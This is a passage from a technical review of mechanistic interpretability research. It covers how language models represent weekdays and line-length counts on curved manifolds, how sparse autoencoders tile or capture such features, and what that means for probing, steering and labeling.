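Engels and colleagues also examined whether the arcs between the days mean anything, using a test close to Olah's of where a model places "midnight on Tuesday". They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", took the activations at layer 30 of 32, and plotted them in the plane of the plain day names. The early versions shifted towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. These results suggest that the arcs do have meaning, but Engels and colleagues did not compare the shifts with those from phrases unrelated to time, or test whether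 the model uses them.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) offered evidence from interventions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged the last token's layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They then drew one smooth closed curve through the seven averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. Neighbouring days are also adjacent on the second curve, because the model gives them most of the probability that doesn't go to its main answer.

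Before intervening, Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the two curves and found correlations of 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations matched the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53. These correlations are weak evidence about the arcs, because any two rings with seven evenly spaced points in the same order would match well, and the extra points measured between days came from the fitted curves. Goodfire, the interpretability company that released the code, describes the model's natural outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle.

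The steering experiment is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day to another in 50 small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight path cut across the middle of the ring, and the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The outputs' total deviation from the curve of natural outputs was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight path for days, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months. Part of this difference may come from the method, since the straight path replaced the entire activation and the curved path replaced only its 64 main PCA components.

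Following the curve therefore seems to steer the model better than cutting across it. But this curve, four layers from the end of the model, represents the *answer* rather than the day named in the question. That close to the output, a point between Monday and Tuesday could lead to a mixture of the two days' probabilities even if the model never produces such a point itself. The published paths are also averages over 16 prompts, which would smooth out any jumps that happened at slightly different steps.

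### Seven spokes

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested whether the arcs are part of the representation or only part of the fitted curve. They reasoned that if the arcs are part of the representation, some inputs should produce activations on them, and moving an activation along an arc should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

They began with sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Using the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues, they moved the day token around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly. They found the same contrast on Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions when they compared steering the day token at layer 2 with steering the answer position at layer 28. The steps became sharper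 as the edit passed through more layers, so late steering seems to be smoother because less processing is left.

Gupta and colleagues then mapped how strongly layer 28 reacts to a tiny change at each point in and around the ring. Earlier research had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie where this sensitivity is low. The map had seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, stretching outwards from the ring like spokes.

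The strength of this pattern depends on the direction of the change. The model was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves for movement along the ring, but only 1.12 times as sensitive averaged over all directions. The corresponding ratios were 6.7 and 1.30 for Mistral 7B, and 1.34 and 1.01 for GPT-2 XL, which showed almost no effect on average. Day names account for much of the change in the output, but seven peaks remained when the researchers excluded those tokens.

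They used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" to test whether the arcs encode time of day. As Engels and colleagues had found, early hours produced shifts towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. However, the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Also, 99.8 percent of the variation with clock time lay outside the weekday plane.

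They also tested whether the small shift affects what the model predicts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the day token halfway to a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along a direction outside the ring that separates "early" from "late" made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model seems to represent "late on Tuesday" mainly by adding a time of day to Tuesday, rather than by moving Tuesday towards Wednesday.

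The arcs might also represent uncertainty, since Wurgaft and colleagues had found that the probability moves gradually from one day to the next. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly they favoured each day. As the balance became more even, the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke. At an even split, they were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty, and their angle from the nearest spoke had hardly changed. Intensity as scaling would predict this if a less certain day is a weaker one. However, a continuous arc would be most plausible between neighbouring days, and their spokes were too close together to separate the activations cleanly.

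Gupta and colleagues found that activations from natural text form seven separate clusters, one for each day, once the effect of the preceding text is removed. They collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. The activations for each day were so widely scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together without turning the ring. This also fits the addition half of the linear representation hypothesis, since other features of the text seem to add much the same vector whatever the day.

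Because every excerpt ended in a day name, this test could not detect other words on the arcs. Engels and colleagues had found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral, so at least one arc may contain something meaningful. But "weekend" is a single point, and a continuum would require many such points.

Gupta and colleagues do not regard the circular order as meaningless, and they are cautious about the sensitivity map. Researchers do not yet know what causes the regions of low sensitivity, or whether these regions reliably mark the activations that a model normally produces. The high sensitivity between days could also come partly from how the curve was drawn, since a different curve through the same seven points would cross different parts of activation space. The tests involving time, uncertainty and natural text are less affected by this problem, and together they are good evidence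 that the weekday arcs are mostly empty.

That conclusion may not extend to other circles and curves. Gupta and colleagues studied only the days of the week, and they note that a concept with exactly seven values is especially likely to look discrete. They leave colour, which varies continuously, for future work.

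## What multidimensional features change for interpretability tools

The weekday circle has only seven values, and Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic without rotating it. A feature that has many values and that a model computes with is a harder test of whether single directions remain a usable unit for reading and changing models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

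The feature is the number of characters so far on the current line. Many documents wrap their lines at a fixed width, and to predict where a line will break, a model has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. The model has to work out both, because its input tokens are plain numbers that do not show how many characters they stand for. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks well at every width.

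### A count that lies on a curve

A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, even though the model does not store the count along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve. Six PCA axes captured 95 percent of the variation among them.

A direction that is good for reading a feature can be a poor one for changing it. On an ideal helix, for example, the point for count t is (cos t, sin t, t). The third coordinate is the count, so a linear probe along that axis reads it exactly. But adding to that coordinate alone usually moves the point off the helix, to a position that represents no count.

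Gurnee and colleagues think the curve is a compromise between putting all 150 counts on one line and giving each count its own dimension. On one line, either neighbouring counts would be very close together or the largest counts would need very long vectors. Giving each count its own dimension would use far too many dimensions. On a curve in six dimensions, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart.

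The researchers also used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with a dictionary of 10 million directions. Ten of these directions represented the character count. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widened as the count grew. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths indicated where the count fell between them. Activations rebuilt from these ten directions followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each direction.

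### Rotating one curve against another

The model uses the curve to detect the end of the line in its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head multiplies the current activation by one learned matrix and each earlier activation by another, then takes the dot product of the first result with each of the others. It draws most on the earlier tokens with the largest dot products. At each line break, the model also stores the width of the line that just ended on a second, similar curve.

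As an idealisation, suppose both curves are circles with one degree per character, so that count i is at angle i and width k is at angle k. A head whose matrices turn the count forward by 5 degrees computes cos(k − i − 5), which is largest when 5 characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored each number on a single axis, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak at any particular distance between them. A plain circle gives a broad peak, since the value is still 0.98 ten characters away from the maximum. The real curve bends through more dimensions, which makes the peak sharper.

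Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" by multiplying the vectors for character counts and line widths by the heads' matrices. In these heads, each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A single head can't distinguish well between all the possible numbers of characters remaining. For example, its output is similar for 5 and 17. The outputs of several heads with different offsets add up to an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters remaining.

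In the last step, a flat boundary separates words that fit on the line from words that do not, because the model's late layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. On real text, that boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token 91 percent of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by intervening:

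- They deleted the six-dimensional subspace from one early layer. This did much more damage than deleting a random subspace of the same size, but only where the next token was a line break.
- They took a prompt that had reached 42 characters, with a limit of 50 and "aluminum" as the next word. They subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for another count. Making the change only within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.
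- They inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. Heads that normally look back to the previous line break now also looked at "@@", and the model's prediction of a line break, originally 79 percent likely, was disrupted. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

The first two interventions are good evidence that the model uses the count subspace. The evidence for the rotation is less direct because it comes from the heads' weights and where they attend.

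### Two descriptions and a "complexity tax"

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten directions and the curve as dual descriptions of one object. Apart from reconstruction error, either the strengths of the ten directions or a position on the curve is enough to determine the count. One can also describe the computation either as many interactions between dictionary directions or as one curve rotating relative to another.

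The first description is much longer. It needs separate directions for the count, the width, and the distance to the limit, plus a list of how they all affect one another. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". A researcher who stops at the dictionary has a true but needlessly complicated account of the model.

The dictionary directions led them to the curves, and they don't conclude that researchers should abandon dictionaries. They had first tried probing and patching without a dictionary, and made little progress. At that stage they were training one-dimensional probes, had not separated the character count from the line width, and did not expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. Drawing a curve also requires knowing which quantity varies along it, which is easy for a character count and hard for most concepts.

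### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

For a ring in a plane, an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using many directions instead of two. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved how many it needs. Suppose a feature of length t fills some region of a d-dimensional subspace, and the SAE may use only k directions at once, with k smaller than d. To rebuild every point to within an error ε, it needs at least

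C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C is a constant. For a plane with one active direction, the exponent is 1, so halving the permitted error doubles this minimum. Once k reaches d, just d directions are enough. But Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that the common penalty on total activation favours extra directions even then.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small, fixed group of directions spans the manifold's subspace and reconstructs every point on the manifold. In *tiling*, each direction covers only part of the manifold. Tiling has a clean form, called shattering, and a messy form, called dilution.

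| Arrangement | Size of the group | Active at any one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About one direction per dimension | The whole group |
| Shattering | Many directions | One or a few, different in each region |
| Dilution | Many directions | Several redundant ones, overlapping between regions |

They first tested SAEs on synthetic data with known answers. They placed 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds. They then trained SAEs with 512 directions, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active directions. With fewer, unrelated groups of directions shared each manifold, and with many more, the result was dilution. Even with four, the capture must have been partial, because most of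 the shapes need at least two directions each, so four directions cannot rebuild four of them exactly.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as temperature, age, colour and year. As they added directions, the explained variation kept rising well beyond the number of dimensions of the manifold. This indicates dilution, because an SAE that captured a concept would explain nearly all the variation it could with a few directions. For the year concept, most of the SAEs had some directions that were active for every tenth year and others that indicated the decade.

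Their examples also include the days of the week, where fragmentation may be less of a problem. If the activations form seven separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found, one direction per day may be a reasonable description. It would omit the order of the days but would not split a continuous feature into pieces.

### Finding the pieces that belong together

To recover a manifold divided among several directions, a researcher has to work out which directions belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped directions by cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail because directions that together capture a subspace may be perpendicular, and directions that tile different parts of a manifold may not be similar either.

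They propose using the pattern of activity instead. Let sᵢ be +1 when direction i is active and −1 when it is not. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of directions and the second over single directions. The number hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how the activity of i and j is related once all the other directions are taken into account, so two directions get little or no coupling if they are active together only because each tends to be active with a third. Capture produces positive couplings, because the whole group is active together. Shattering produces negative ones, because one tile's activity excludes the others, and dilution produces a mixture. The method groups directions with strong couplings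 of either sign.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures for grouping directions, using three directions each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is, separated the three concepts best. Cosine similarity did not separate them, but the test covered only nine directions, and cosine similarity did find the original calendar circles. It can therefore miss manifolds, but does not always do so. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups directions by whether they fit in a common low-dimensional subspace, which can put perpendicular directions in the same group.

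On a full SAE, the Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a new manifold that seems to represent the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping features this way a workaround, because the couplings in a diluted dictionary are often too mixed to give clear groups.

### Unstable dictionaries, brittle steering and misleading labels

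Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain several known problems with SAEs, including that SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different directions. A curve can be tiled equally well in many ways, so this need not mean that any of the dictionaries is wrong. As evidence, they compared different SAEs and found that the individual directions matched poorly, but that the SAEs' activity matched well when the comparison was limited to inputs from one manifold.

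A related worry is that a larger dictionary will keep cutting the same curve into finer pieces. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that SAEs trained on a toy circle could reduce their loss slightly this way. In Haiku, however, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line fixes where these ranges fall. A closed ring has no such starting point, so the way a dictionary divides it may be less stable.

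Curved features also make steering harder. If a direction covers only one part of a curve, pushing an activation far along it moves the activation off the curve, much as in the helix example. This may explain why Wurgaft and colleagues got better results by steering along a curve. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested one common steering method on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the examples used to compute the vector agreed on its direction, and when the activations for and against the behaviour were well separated along it. Braun concludes that steering fails where a straight line approximates the behaviour poorly. But the evidence is correlational, and a behaviour can lack a clear direction without lying on a curve.

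The third problem is labeling. Researchers usually label a dictionary direction by reading the texts that activate it most, which can give a narrow or wrong impression when the direction is one tile of a multidimensional feature. In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of directions that were vaguely about line breaks and could not tell them apart by reading examples. They saw the differences only when they plotted each direction's activity on text of known widths.

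Some researchers have responded by building subspaces into the dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi replace single directions with groups of directions and limit how many groups are active. In Mistral 7B, an ordinary SAE spread its main representation of the months over 12 directions, whereas their method used two groups, one of which contained the whole ring in calendar order. In GPT-2, their method also reduced absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on cases that a more specific one covers. However, it rebuilt the activations less accurately. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used similar blocks of directions on synthetic sums of manifolds. Single blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of a manifold's variation, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary SAE, but the data matched the assumptions behind the blocks exactly. Their results on real networks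 come from image models, where the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

### The case for keeping single directions

These changes don't affect a researcher who wants to detect one fixed property. A probe for "Tuesday", or for "the next word will not fit", requires only a direction. Olah expected most existing methods to still work with small changes for much the same reason.

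*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) keeps the 2022 formula, with one direction per feature. It assumes that only a few features are active on any text and that their values can be recovered from the activation. It proves that if every combination of up to K features can occur, these "atomic" features are essentially unique. No other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many active features.

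Under a second theorem, a well-trained SAE with m directions recovers every atom that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore add rarer atoms while keeping the common ones. Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

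| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features of a small SAE reappear in all larger ones | About 70% of the directions in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger sizes |
| SAEs trained on different texts share features | 26–59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for PCA axes |
| Large SAEs contain both broad features and their specific cases | Average recovery was best at the two largest sizes, at every level of three hierarchies |

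The third prediction is the most surprising, because researchers had often seen broad features split and disappear as SAEs grew. Peng and colleagues found that some return in larger SAEs. In an SAE with 512 directions, one feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96 percent of words beginning with "ab". The matching feature was active on only 24 percent at 2,048 directions, but on 95 percent at 131,072. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active directions as the largest. Much splitting may therefore come from too strict a limit on active directions, which is also the condition in Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem.

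These results are evidence against the view that SAE features are mostly arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that features are one-dimensional, because the ten directions for Haiku's character count also persist across dictionary sizes, even though each covers only a section of a curve. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the layer-by-layer activations where other researchers found the circles.

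They do argue that circular concepts fit the theory. They gave one of the embedding models all 366 dates of the year and picked out twelve SAE features related to months. Applying PCA to the twelve activation strengths alone, without the features' directions, still produced a loop in calendar order. Eight colour features likewise produced a loop of hues. Neighbouring features are active together on neighbouring dates, and that overlap is enough to create the shape. But SAE features that each covered part of a single circular feature, with some overlap, would produce the same loop, so this shows that the theory can accommodate circles without showing that it describes them better.

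The idealised weekday circle does not meet the theory's requirement that any small set of atomic directions be clearly independent, because Tuesday's direction on that circle is a combination of Monday's and Wednesday's. The seven days could all be atoms only if extra dimensions kept their directions far enough from a common plane. The uniqueness theorem also assumes that any small set of atoms can occur together, but a token that names Monday does not also name Thursday.
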